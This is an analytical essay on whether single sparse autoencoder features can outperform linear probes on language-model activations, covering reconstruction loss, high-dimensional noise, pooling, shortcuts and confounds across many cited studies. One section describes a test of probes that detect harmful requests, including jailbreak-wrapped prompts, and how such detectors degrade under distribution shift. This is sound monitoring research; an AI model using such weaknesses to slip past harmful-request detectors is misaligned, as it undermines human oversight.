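An SAE learns to keep its squared error low, so it can lose a direction that a probe needs if that direction carries little variance. Suppose the total variance of the stream is 100, and a concept shifts the mean by 0.3 along a direction in which the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Along that direction, d is 3 and the AUC is 0.98. With equally many positives and negatives, the variance along it is 0.15² + 0.1² = 0.0325, or 0.03% of the total. An SAE could ignore this direction and still explain 99.9% of the variance.

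The sparsity penalty makes such losses more likely. Google DeepMind trained the SAEs it released for Gemma 2 with a fixed penalty λ for each active feature. If a concept adds a signal of strength a along a direction that no other feature covers, activating a feature for it lowers the squared error by at most a². This improves the training objective only if a² is larger than λ, so training tends to drop weaker signals, however well they separate the classes.

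Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the effect of this loss in a 2025 test on detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected probes on SAE features to work better on new kinds of prompts, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, Smith and colleagues hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model drop its safeguards. They also made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless by changing the task, for example to counting the words in the text. A second test set of 3,850 prompts measured performance under distribution shift. It drew on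 other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewrites that were not in the training data. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

A linear probe on the residual stream at layer 20 had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on held-out prompts of the same kind and 0.999 on the shifted prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, and five closed most of the gap. The features also did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but on the shifted prompts they did distinctly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

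They suspected that the SAE had seen too few real conversations, so they continued its training on chats with the model. This closed about half the gap to the whole-space probe, and the best single feature sometimes came close to the probe. Varying the extra training made no clear difference, though they suggest their measurements may have been too noisy to show one.

They also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction. On held-out prompts of the same kind, it scored about 0.002 below the probe on the original activations. On the shifted prompts, it scored 0.048 below with the original SAE and 0.039 below with the one trained on chats. If these are differences in AUC, the probe on the reconstruction ranks the harmless prompt above the harmful one in about one pair in 20 on the shifted prompts, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations.

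This control separates the effect of limiting the number of features from the effect of the SAE's errors. On familiar prompts, a probe on the reconstruction did almost as well as one on the original activations, so lost information cannot explain why a single feature failed. The signal was in the SAE but spread over several features. On the shifted prompts, even a probe that could use all the features did worse, so the SAE's errors account for part of the gap.

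That still doesn't prove that the SAE erased the relevant information. Several directions separate the familiar prompts almost perfectly, so the probe on the reconstruction may have learned one that works less well on the shifted prompts even though a better one was available. A second probe, trained on reconstructions of the shifted prompts, would test whether a better direction survived.

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the poor performance of the sparse probes, and guess that several are true at once:

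- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of features for it.
- The SAE may have learned the right concepts, but not cleanly.
- The SAE may lack some of the directions that matter.
- The SAE may represent accidental patterns in the data as well as it represents the real signal, so that choosing a few features does not favour the real one.

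They add that the comparison may understate how useful SAEs are. In an early version of the data, one of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed such differences before training any probe, which helped the whole-space probe too. They also cite a parallel study by Bricken and colleagues that found a slight advantage for SAE features in detecting biology-related misuse. The evidence in that task may have been spread throughout the prompt, whereas in Gemma, information about harmful intent seems to collect at the end of the user's message.

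### What the test shows about SAEs

Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the post, arguing that probes on a few features do not test whether an SAE represents concepts clearly or completely. Even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not work better on new data. In his view, the experiment tests whether relying on a few sensible concepts helps a classifier, a question about interpretability in general. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the features and exclude the irrelevant ones.

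One of the post's authors replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept for the model or because the SAE is poor. He added that the team lost confidence in SAEs because of several failed applications, not just this test.

Another commenter suggested that the SAE may have learned the model's own concept, "schmarmful intent", which differs slightly from the benchmark's. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels would then beat the SAE feature even if the feature described the model more accurately. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

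Both objections are strong against the one-feature and 20-feature results but weaker against the reconstruction result. The probe on the reconstruction could use every feature, so it did not need one feature, or a few, to capture harmful intent. Marks himself counts poor reconstruction as a limitation of SAEs in particular.

### Surface features and abstract ones

Some concepts may suit single features better than others. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained a small language model with unusually readable MLP units. Each unit in the block he analysed multiplies the outputs of two detectors, each between 0 and 1, so it is strongly active only when both detectors are. In the second-to-last layer, he compared the best single unit with the best linear combination of all the units in the block. The table shows their AUC on held-out text for five kinds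 of token, starting with the one where the best unit trails by the most.

| Kind of token | All units combined | Best unit alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 0.82 | 0.75 | −0.07 |
| Start of a word | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.06 |
| Punctuation | 0.91 | 0.86 | −0.05 |
| Digit | 0.94 | 0.97 | +0.03 |
| Newline | 0.97 | 1.00 | +0.03 |

Oskin concludes that single units detect these surface properties about as well as the block does. That is clearly true of newlines and digits but less convincing for capitalised words. If the scores were normally distributed, the best unit's AUC of 0.75 would correspond to d = 0.95 and the block's 0.82 to D = 1.29, so the unit would have only about half of the block's D². The comparison also covers only one block in one layer, and a probe on the whole residual stream might do better than either the unit or the block.

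He had no labels for the more abstract patterns in the deep layers, so he removed the block's output and measured how much the model's loss rose. He then added back an approximation of the output that used only r directions, and increased r until the loss recovered. Four directions restored 95% of the effect in the first layer, but it took about 256 near the end of the model. One pattern there responds to clause and sentence boundaries, including words such as "But", "If" and "When". It involves 21 units, and no single unit reproduces it.

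He also found that in every layer, a single direction accounted for 74% to 90% of the variance in the block's output. In the second-to-last layer, restoring that direction alone recovered only 3.7% of the loss. An SAE trained on squared error could reproduce such a direction very well and still miss most of what the model uses.

These results come from a single training run of a model with only 125 million parameters and an unusual design. The contrast between surface and abstract concepts also relies on two different measures, because Oskin calculated AUCs for the surface properties and counted directions for the rest. Measuring how much worse the best single unit is than the block at detecting an abstract concept would require labelled examples of that concept. The results do fit those from the toxicity, sentiment and reasoning probes. Only the toxicity probe, the one closest to a list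 of words, was easy to predict from a few features.

### Recognising voices in the monkey brain

Groups of neurons in the brain can also identify something that the individual neurons identify poorly. Giamundo, Trapeau and colleagues (2025), in *Voice identity invariance by anterior temporal lobe neurons*, recorded from two macaques in a brain area that responds strongly to the calls of other macaques. They played 25 calls, five from each of five unfamiliar animals, and analysed 217 neurons that responded to at least one call. For each neuron, they measured how much more strongly it responded to its preferred caller than to the others.

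They then trained one classifier on the 44 most selective neurons and another on the 44 least selective. Both identified the caller more often than the 20% expected by chance. The classifier trained on the most selective neurons was more accurate, but its accuracy peaked 120 milliseconds after the call began, compared with 80 milliseconds for the other. A classifier using the whole population reached 88% accuracy. Giamundo and colleagues conclude that the area relies on a distributed code, to which a few highly selective neurons contribute more precise information.

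The broadly tuned neurons are the closest parallel to features with a small d. A search for the best individual neurons would have missed them, yet together they carry information about the caller. The experiment cannot show how much they add beyond the selective neurons, because the two groups may carry much of the same information. The main analysis also pooled neurons from both animals. Neurons in different brains don't share noise, so a classifier on the pooled data may do better or worse than one on the same number of neurons from a single brain.

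## How can a single feature beat a probe on the whole stream?

A feature that is a projection of the residual stream can't, in principle, beat the best linear classifier on the whole stream, because that classifier could use the same direction. But researchers train probes on a limited number of texts, and a trained probe can lose for several reasons. It may have too few texts to estimate its weights well. The feature may not be a linear function of the stream, in which case the argument doesn't apply. The feature and probe scores may combine the tokens of a text differently. Or the probe may have learned a pattern in its training data that fails on new texts.

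### Too few texts for too many weights

The simplest trained probe is the nearest-mean classifier. It averages the activation vectors of each class and assigns a new text to the class with the closer average, so its weights are the difference between the two averages.

Suppose the vector has p coordinates, uncorrelated within the classes and each with a standard deviation of 1, and the researcher has n training texts per class. The estimated difference is the true difference plus an error:

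Δ̂ = Δ + ε

Each class average has a sampling variance of 1/n in every coordinate, so each entry of ε has a variance of 2/n. The Cohen's d of a classifier with weights Δ̂ is

d(Δ̂) = Δ̂ᵀΔ / ‖Δ̂‖

In the numerator the errors average out to zero, which leaves ΔᵀΔ = D². In the length ‖Δ̂‖ they don't, because squaring makes every error positive. Each coordinate adds 2/n, so the squared length is about D² + 2p/n, and the classifier achieves a separation of roughly

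d ≈ D² / √(D² + 2p/n)

Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has width p = 2,304. If one coordinate has d = 2 and the rest are useless, then D = 2.

| Training texts per class | Separation achieved | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1.36 | 0.83 |
| 5,000 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0.92 |

With 50 texts per class, the probe is only a little better than chance, although one of its coordinates has an AUC of 0.92 by itself. The probe's weight on that coordinate is about right. The other 2,303 weights are small, typically about 0.2, but together they add more noise to the score than the good coordinate adds signal.

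A search by effect size avoids the problem. With 50 texts per class, the largest |d| among the 2,303 useless coordinates will be about 0.74, while the useful one will have a measured |d| of 2, give or take 0.25. The search therefore picks the useful coordinate almost every time, and a threshold on it gives the full AUC of 0.92.

Searching for the best feature adds much less noise than estimating a weight for every coordinate. Searching a million useless features instead of 2,303 would raise the largest |d| only from 0.74 to about 1.0. A nearest-mean probe's separation would fall from 0.41 to 0.02 if it had a million uncorrelated coordinates.

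This advantage depends on the concept being concentrated in the basis the researcher searches. Suppose instead that 100 of the 2,304 coordinates have d = 0.3 and the rest have d = 0, so D = 3. With 50 texts per class, the probe achieves a separation of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.74, while no single coordinate has an AUC above 0.58. Rotating the axes in the first example also removes the advantage, because the probe still reaches 0.61 but no coordinate has a useful d.

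### Noise accumulation

Statisticians met this problem when classifying tumours from the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Fan and Fan (2008) analysed the nearest-mean classifier, with each feature divided by its standard deviation, in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*. They proved that as the number of features grows much faster than the number of samples, the classifier can become no better than guessing, even when the two classes are perfectly separable. Whether this happens depends on how large D² is compared with √(p/n). The formula above gives the same condition, because when 2p/n is much larger than D², the separation is approximately D²√(n/2p).

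Estimating the correlations between features as well makes the problem worse. Fisher's linear discriminant estimates the ideal weights Σ⁻¹Δ by inverting the sample covariance matrix, which is impossible when there are fewer texts than coordinates. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) describes a result by Bickel and Levina that ignoring the correlations gives better classifiers in high dimensions, but a classifier that ignores them can't use helper features.

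*Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates the effect with 100 observations of 1,000 features, of which only the first 10 differ between the classes. The first two features separate the classes well. Features after the tenth add only noise, and with 200 features, the noise outweighs the signal.

The remedy in this literature is to select features first. Fan and Fan proved that the two-sample t-statistic can pick out every useful feature and no useless one, provided the weakest useful feature is not too weak for the sample size. The t-statistic ranks features in the same order as |d| when the classes are the same size and equally variable, so this result is the best theoretical support for ranking features by effect size.

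However, even selecting exactly the features that differ between the classes may keep too many. In the nearest-mean formula, adding a feature always raises the separation if its true d is above √(2/n), the standard error of a small d. With n = 50 texts per class, this threshold is 0.2. Adding a weaker feature can lower the separation.

Choosing a cut-off is harder when useful features are both rare and weak. *Feature selection by Higher Criticism thresholding* (2008) divides such problems into a region where a well-chosen cut-off gives accurate classification and a region where the useful features are so rare and weak that every cut-off fails. Higher criticism compares the number of features that pass each possible cut-off with the number expected to pass by chance, and picks the cut-off where the surplus is largest relative to its standard error. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference,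 Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) recommends searching for the cut-off only among the top tenth of features.

Cut-offs that limit the share of false positives, as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does, succeed in a substantially smaller part of the diagram. They are too strict for this purpose because a classifier can tolerate some useless features if it gains enough useful ones. A researcher who keeps only the features that pass a strict correction can therefore end up with a poor classifier and mistake those few features for the whole concept.

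### How much regularisation repairs

Researchers almost always regularise probes trained on thousands of dimensions, and the choice of method matters. An L2 penalty, on the squared length of the weight vector, treats all directions alike. When the noise is the same in every direction, the estimated difference Δ̂ is already the best estimate such a method can produce, so no L2 penalty raises the example's AUC of 0.61 by a useful amount. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, favours solutions that use few coordinates, as does keeping only the top k features. Either can recover most of the 0.92, but only because the useful direction is one of the axes.

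Probing real activations is easier than the example suggests. Much of their variance usually lies in relatively few directions, and if the concept lies there too, the effective p is far smaller than the width of the stream. An L2 penalty then helps a lot, because it discourages the probe from relying on the many low-variance directions.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test because it used few labelled examples and included a nearest-mean direction, called DiffMean. The researchers took 500 concept descriptions for each of four layers in Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they had a language model write texts expressing it and trained detectors on 144 examples, half of them positive. The test texts included deliberately difficult negatives, such as texts that use a related word in another sense.

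| Detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Best single SAE feature, chosen on the training examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 |

If the noise filled 2,304 equal dimensions, DiffMean would need a true D of about 4.5 to reach 0.942 from 72 examples per class. That D corresponds to an AUC above 0.999. These concepts may be that easy to separate, but it seems more likely that the noise has fewer effective dimensions. Each text also supplies many tokens to average over.

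Either way, with thousands of dimensions and only 144 examples, a single feature should have had the advantage, but it still lost. The concepts also came from descriptions of SAE features, which favoured it further. It was at a disadvantage in the smaller model, where Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version but tested them on the instruction-tuned version. The word counts also show that vocabulary gives away much of the answer, which may help every detector and narrow the differences between them.

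Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on the last token's activations in Gemma 2 9B for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, covering topics such as grammar, sentiment, fake news and the sports that athletes play. They expected SAE features to help most when training data were poor, so they varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and the share of randomly flipped labels from 0% to 50%.

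To keep the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a researcher who picks whichever method scores best on validation data. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods, including logistic regression with an L2 penalty, improved that researcher's test results. On average it did not, for any number of examples or any class balance, and with ample, balanced data it slightly lowered the average AUC. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are flipped, so in that setting they compared a 128-feature SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again had no advantage.

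These SAE probes used 16 or 128 features, so the experiment did not test a single feature with scarce data. But on real activations, ordinary regularisation removed most of the handicap that the formula predicts. The noise that accumulates over thousands of weights is mainly a danger for probes with little or badly tuned regularisation.

### Features that are not linear

An SAE feature passes its projection through a nonlinear function. The SAEs that Google released for Gemma 2 use a JumpReLU, which outputs the value unchanged if it is above a threshold and zero otherwise. Because of this nonlinearity, an SAE feature can have a larger d than the best linear classifier.

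Suppose projections onto the best direction in the stream average 0 for other texts and 4 for French texts, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, so D = 4. A JumpReLU feature applies a threshold of 2 to this projection. The feature is zero on nearly all other texts, which removes most of the spread in that class and raises d to about 4.7. AUC falls slightly, from 0.998 to about 0.99, because the feature gives every text below the threshold the same value and so no longer ranks them. The feature and the direction both classify 97.7% of texts correctly.

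On a single token, a linear classifier can make any yes-or-no decision that thresholds a ReLU or JumpReLU feature, because the feature exceeds a given value exactly when the projection onto its encoder direction exceeds some value. The nonlinearity can inflate d, but it cannot improve the best achievable accuracy. It can raise AUC only in the unusual case where the projection ranks texts worse than chance below the threshold. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature fires also depends on how strong the other features are, so a TopK feature can make decisions that no single direction can.

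The nonlinearity matters more when researchers combine many tokens. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) predicted whether a clinical trial would finish or stop early from its registered protocol. Shen ran about 6,000 past protocols through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded which features fired on at least one token, and trained a sparse probe on these on/off values. Shen compared three sets of features from the same layer: 65,536 SAE features, the same number of random directions, and the 4,096 raw coordinates of the stream. Balanced accuracy (50% for guessing) was 64.8% with the SAE, 62.9% with random directions and 56.9% with the coordinates.

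The SAE's advantage over the raw coordinates doesn't show that sparse features beat the whole stream, because the comparison severely limited the coordinates. Shen kept only the 2 largest on each token and recorded only whether each was present. Just 96 coordinates occurred in a useful share of protocols, between 1% and 50%. A probe that Shen trained on the actual values of the full activations reached 70.4%, against 69.3% for a probe on the actual values of SAE features, a difference well within the margin of error.

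The random directions, which were not trained, came within 1.9 percentage points of the SAE, also within the margin of error. On a second task, estimating how many participants a trial would enrol, a probe with 408 random directions had the same average error as one with 107 SAE features. Much of the sparse probe's gain over the coordinates therefore came from having many thresholded features to choose from, regardless of their directions.

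SAE features did much better when used one at a time. For 167 attributes that experts had marked in trial criteria, such as pregnancy or allergy, the best SAE feature reached an average F1 of 0.399, compared with 0.221 for the best random direction and 0.137 for the best coordinate. Learned directions therefore concentrate these attributes more than arbitrary ones do. Shen did not report a trained probe on the same attributes, so we can't tell whether any single feature would have beaten one.

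### Different ways of combining tokens

Scoring a whole text requires a rule for combining the scores of its tokens, which researchers call pooling. Averaging suits evidence spread over the whole text, while taking the maximum suits evidence in one or two words. If the feature and the probe use different rules, a difference in their results could come from the pooling rather than from the detectors themselves.

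Suppose each text has 100 tokens, and a linear probe's score varies independently across tokens with a standard deviation of 1. In each positive text, one token scores 6 higher. Averaging over tokens leaves a difference of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so d = 0.6 and the AUC is 0.66. A feature that uses the same direction but fires only above 4 is active in 97.7% of positive texts and 0.3% of negative ones, so its AUC is 0.99. The feature looks far better than the probe, but taking the maximum of the probe's score over tokens instead of the average also gives an AUC above 0.99.

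Kantamneni and colleagues found this effect while trying to explain the slight advantage that Bricken and colleagues had reported for SAE features. Bricken and colleagues took each feature's maximum over all tokens and did the same to each raw coordinate for the baseline. The maximum makes sense for SAE features, which are usually off and fire when something relevant appears, but little sense for raw coordinates, which have no special meaning individually.

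On last-token activations, SAE probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use the maximum over tokens and the baselines still saw only the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6%. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the baseline a learned pooling rule, in which a vector q sets each token's weight and a vector v sets its score, and SAE probes won on 8.7%. The table shows the AUC of SAE probes with 128 features on some of the tasks where pooling mattered.

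| Task | Stream, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, maximum | Stream, learned pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in tweets | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

On all four tasks, the SAE probe does worse than the whole-space probe when both see only the last token, but better when only the SAE probe also sees the other tokens. Learned pooling eliminates or reverses the SAE probe's lead on the tweets, hate speech and Manhattan tasks. On the disease task, the SAE features keep a small lead.

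Agarwal (2026), in *POOLBENCH*, compared 19 pooling rules on the stream alone, using 17 concepts and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most texts were 300 to 500 tokens long. Across all concepts, a hierarchical rule had an average AUC of 0.780, the plain average 0.770, the last token 0.764 and the maximum of each coordinate 0.748. Some concepts were easy under nearly every rule and others were hopeless under all of them, which shrinks the differences between these averages. On concepts of medium difficulty, the hierarchical rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113.

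Differences of that size are larger than the gap between DiffMean and the best SAE feature in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Their paper describes pooling as the maximum over tokens in one place and as the average in another, so it is unclear which rule produced that gap. If they averaged, the score would have dropped most for an SAE feature that fires on one decisive word.

### Shortcuts

A single feature can beat a probe when the probe has learned patterns in its training data that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose all the French training texts are news articles and all the others are blog posts. One feature detects French with d = 2, another detects news with d = 2, and the two are uncorrelated within the classes. The best probe on the training data weights them equally and reaches an AUC of 0.98. On new texts where French and news are unrelated and half the texts are news, the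 news feature adds only noise, and the probe's AUC falls to 0.79. The French feature alone still has an AUC of 0.92. If the new French texts are instead blog posts and the others are news, the probe's AUC falls to 0.5.

A researcher who searched by d on the same training data would be as likely to choose the news feature as the French one, and the news feature is useless on the new texts. So using a single feature protects against shortcuts only if the researcher has some other reason to choose the right one, such as a reliable description of what it detects.

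In Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, the sparse probes did worse than the whole-space probe on new kinds of prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight more datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, and SAE probes usually did worse than logistic regression there too. In three of the datasets they changed the language of the texts, and in three they altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The other two were existing, more extreme versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment.

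In one of these tasks, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences. The feature detects something narrower than the concept, because it responds strongly to the English phrase, more weakly to translations into other languages, and not at all to the French one.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to remove shortcuts by having OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by relevance, based on their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant raised the AUC on the shifted texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and the method failed on a third. These gains were small compared with the losses the shift had caused. The descriptions were also imperfect. For "living room", the feature o1 ranked last, supposedly about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight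 on the French sentences, at 0.65.

Probes on the whole stream may have learned the wrong thing in Agarwal's benchmark. Its five hardest concepts, which include hedging and statements about causes, mostly scored about 0.4, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Agarwal concludes that the models do not represent these concepts accessibly in the layers tested. But the negatives were the same passages as the positives, with a few words changed. If the two versions of a passage ended up in different cross-validation folds, a probe that had memorised one version would give the wrong answer for the other. That would produce scores consistently below chance. A single feature has too little capacity to memorise passages, so it might do better in such a test.

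### Clean cases are rare

A clean case would be a single feature, chosen on training data, that beats a well-regularised probe on new texts when both read the same tokens. None of these four studies clearly reports one, although two include conditions that should favour single features.

Kantamneni and colleagues report the AUC of both the best single SAE feature and logistic regression on the last token for 11 tasks. The regression had the higher AUC on all 11, by a median of 0.04. The gap was 0.001 for "living room", 0.052 for basketball players and 0.35 for a task about beliefs. The tasks are not a random sample, because the researchers listed the single features they found most interesting. That selection probably favours the features, since several were included because they fit their task well.

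The closest to a clear win for a single feature is on CoLA, a set of sentences that people labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fires on ungrammatical text and has an AUC of 0.76 against the labels. Many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels looked ungrammatical to them. They had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label on about 25%. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the majority more often than a probe with 128 SAE features, which did considerably better than logistic regression.

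This doesn't show that the feature detects grammar better, because the feature and the probes were about equally accurate over all the sentences by the new verdicts. If the feature did better on the disputed quarter, it must have done worse on the rest. The probes were trained on the original labels, so it isn't surprising that they repeated some of the labels' errors. The new verdicts are also open to dispute. One sentence counted as mislabelled is "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual English but not wrong.

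When a feature does beat a probe, a researcher can find out why by using the feature's encoder weights as a linear probe and pooling its scores in the same way. If this encoder probe does as well as the feature, the trained probe could have used that direction, but training did not find it. If the cause was estimation error, training on more texts will narrow the gap. If the gap appears only on texts of a new kind, a shortcut is the more likely cause. If the encoder probe does clearly worse than the feature, the feature's advantage comes from its threshold or, in a TopK SAE, from competition with other features.

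## Can a large effect size belong to something other than the concept?

If two sets of texts differ in the concept and also in something else, Cohen's d can't show which difference a feature responds to. Neither correcting for chance nor testing on fresh texts from the same source helps, because the second difference is as real as the first.

### An audit of GPT-2's mistakes

Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for SAE features that distinguish the prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong from those it gets right. They gave the model 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should continue with "Mary". A program built the prompts from four sentence patterns, 29 first names, eight places and eight objects. The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. For each prompt, they averaged the values of 24,576 SAE features over the last three tokens, then compared the failures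 with the successes.

About 96% of the features had a d between −0.2 and 0.2. The strongest, number 17,491, had d = 2.93 and averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. It fired on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes.

If the feature's values were normally distributed, a d of 2.93 would mean an AUC of 0.98. But the feature is off on most prompts, so the on/off formula fits better:

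AUC = 0.5 + (42/61 − 3/239)/2 = 0.84

This matches the 0.839 that Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured. The normal formula implies the feature misranks about one pair in 50, but it actually misranks about one in six, counting ties as half.

Unequal class sizes explain part of the gap. An on/off feature with these firing rates has d = 2.91 in this dataset, where successes outnumber failures four to one, but would have d = 2.0 with equal class sizes.

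### Ten strong features and one signal

The ten features with the largest effect sizes had d between 2.66 and 2.93. If they were uncorrelated within the classes, their combined effect size (the square root of the sum of squares) would be D = 8.8, which is almost perfect separation. But Moghadasi and Ghaderi got a very different result when they trained classifiers on the top features and on the raw residual stream.

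| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best feature | 0.839 |
| Top 5 | 0.838 |
| Top 10 | 0.837 |
| Top 20 | 0.872 |
| Top 50 | 0.920 |
| Top 100 | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw residual stream (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

Nine more features, each with a d above 2.6, added nothing to the first because they are redundant. All ten are close to zero on the successes and probably fire on the same failures. The improvement came from features with smaller effect sizes, which fire on some of the remaining failures.

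Fifty features did about as well as the whole residual stream, so ranking by d did capture most of the information once enough features were included. The comparison may slightly overstate how well the features did, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi seem to have ranked them on all 300 prompts, including those they later used for testing.

### The word "keys"

Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, describes feature 17,491 as a detector of terms about encryption and security keys. None of the prompts is about encryption, but one of the eight objects is "the keys". That object appears in 45 prompts, and the feature is essentially inactive on the other 255. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93%) and on 19 of the others (7.5%).

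So the feature detects a word, and in this dataset the word predicts failure. A researcher could get almost the same d, 2.91, without looking inside the model, by scoring each prompt 1 if it contains "keys" and 0 if it doesn't.

When Moghadasi and Ghaderi left out the 45 prompts, the largest d fell to about 1.4, and the number of features that passed the Holm correction fell from 146 to 5. Even 1.4 is probably too high, because only 19 failures remained. With so few, the largest d among 24,576 independent, normally distributed features would be about 1.0 from noise alone. Chance could also account for about 20 of the 31 features whose d still exceeded 0.8.

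They also generated four more sets of 300 prompts with different random seeds. GPT-2 failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" prompts in every set, so the effect of the word is robust. But feature 17,491, the headline "failure feature", ranked first only in the original set. Three other features, all from the original top five, ranked first in the new sets. If the top features are near-copies of one another, small changes in the sample are enough to reorder them.

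Finally, they subtracted the feature's contribution from the residual stream in the 45 "keys" prompts. If the feature caused the failures, the model should have improved, but the number of correct answers fell from three to two. This rules out the simple explanation that this one feature causes the errors. It doesn't show that the signal shared by the other nine features is harmless, since those features were still in place.

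The audit also found a much more plausible feature. It was more active on successes (d = −1.01), and its label concerns granting or offering something to others, which every prompt describes. But its effect was not significant after Holm correction once the "keys" prompts were removed. A label that fits the task is weak evidence, particularly when a researcher reads the labels after ranking thousands of features.

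### Reasoning features that respond to phrases

The confound in the GPT-2 audit was easy to find because the prompts came from a short list of objects. Confounds are harder to find for abstract concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by George Ma and colleagues, examines features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. Reasoning text also has distinctive phrases, such as "wait", "let's" and "first, I need to", so a feature that detects them would score well too.

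Ma and colleagues tested six models in 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking score. In each, they selected the 100 highest-ranked features. In the 14 main configurations, where they ranked features by d, the average d of the selected features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

They then tested whether a few words were enough to activate these features. For each feature, they listed the tokens that activated it most on reasoning text, inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of ordinary text, and measured d between 500 altered and 500 unaltered passages. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as putting three at the start, and kept the largest effect.

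In the main configurations, 45% to 90% of the features responded to the inserted tokens with a d of at least 0.2, and 23% to 66% reached 0.8. A d of 0.2 is a low bar, equivalent to an AUC of 0.56, although chance would rarely produce it with so many passages. The inserted tokens sometimes had a larger effect than real reasoning. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they produced an average d of 1.47, while mathematical reasoning produced 0.89. The older Gemma 2 models were much less sensitive, and at most 8% of their features reached 0.8.

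This test shows that certain tokens are enough to activate a feature, which is not always a defect. For example, three French words in an English passage should activate a French feature. The result counts against the reasoning features only because reasoning is supposed to involve more than the words associated with it.

Some features barely responded to the inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each main configuration, 248 in total, and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to the claim that they detect reasoning. Gemini guessed what pattern each feature detects, then wrote texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that avoid the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature above half its maximum on real reasoning. A paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below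 5% of that maximum.

Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features. One fires on sentences of the form "To do this, you first need to… Then you must…", including advice to tourists on how to reach a ruined temple. Another fires on words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step instructions, including some for packing china.

The test was very hard to pass, because Gemini could see what activated each feature and had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. A feature that tracks reasoning well but imperfectly would probably fail. Running the same procedure on a French feature would show whether any feature can pass. Some of the paraphrases are also debatable. One original text deliberates about a sum ("Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers"), while its paraphrase just states how to solve it. Ma and colleagues say that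 reasoning may be spread over many features, or that some features may mix reasoning with its typical phrases. They don't conclude that models lack representations of reasoning.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such features. They model the activation vector of a reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, all perpendicular to one another and to v₁. Its average squared length is 1, so b sets its strength.

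Suppose an SAE has exactly one feature for each of the k directions. It chooses feature values zᵢ to minimise

‖h − Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Because the directions are perpendicular, each value can be chosen separately. If h has a component x > 0 along a direction, the SAE minimises (x − z)² + λz. Setting the derivative to zero gives z = x − λ/2, so the penalty shrinks each component by λ/2, or to zero if the component is smaller than λ/2.

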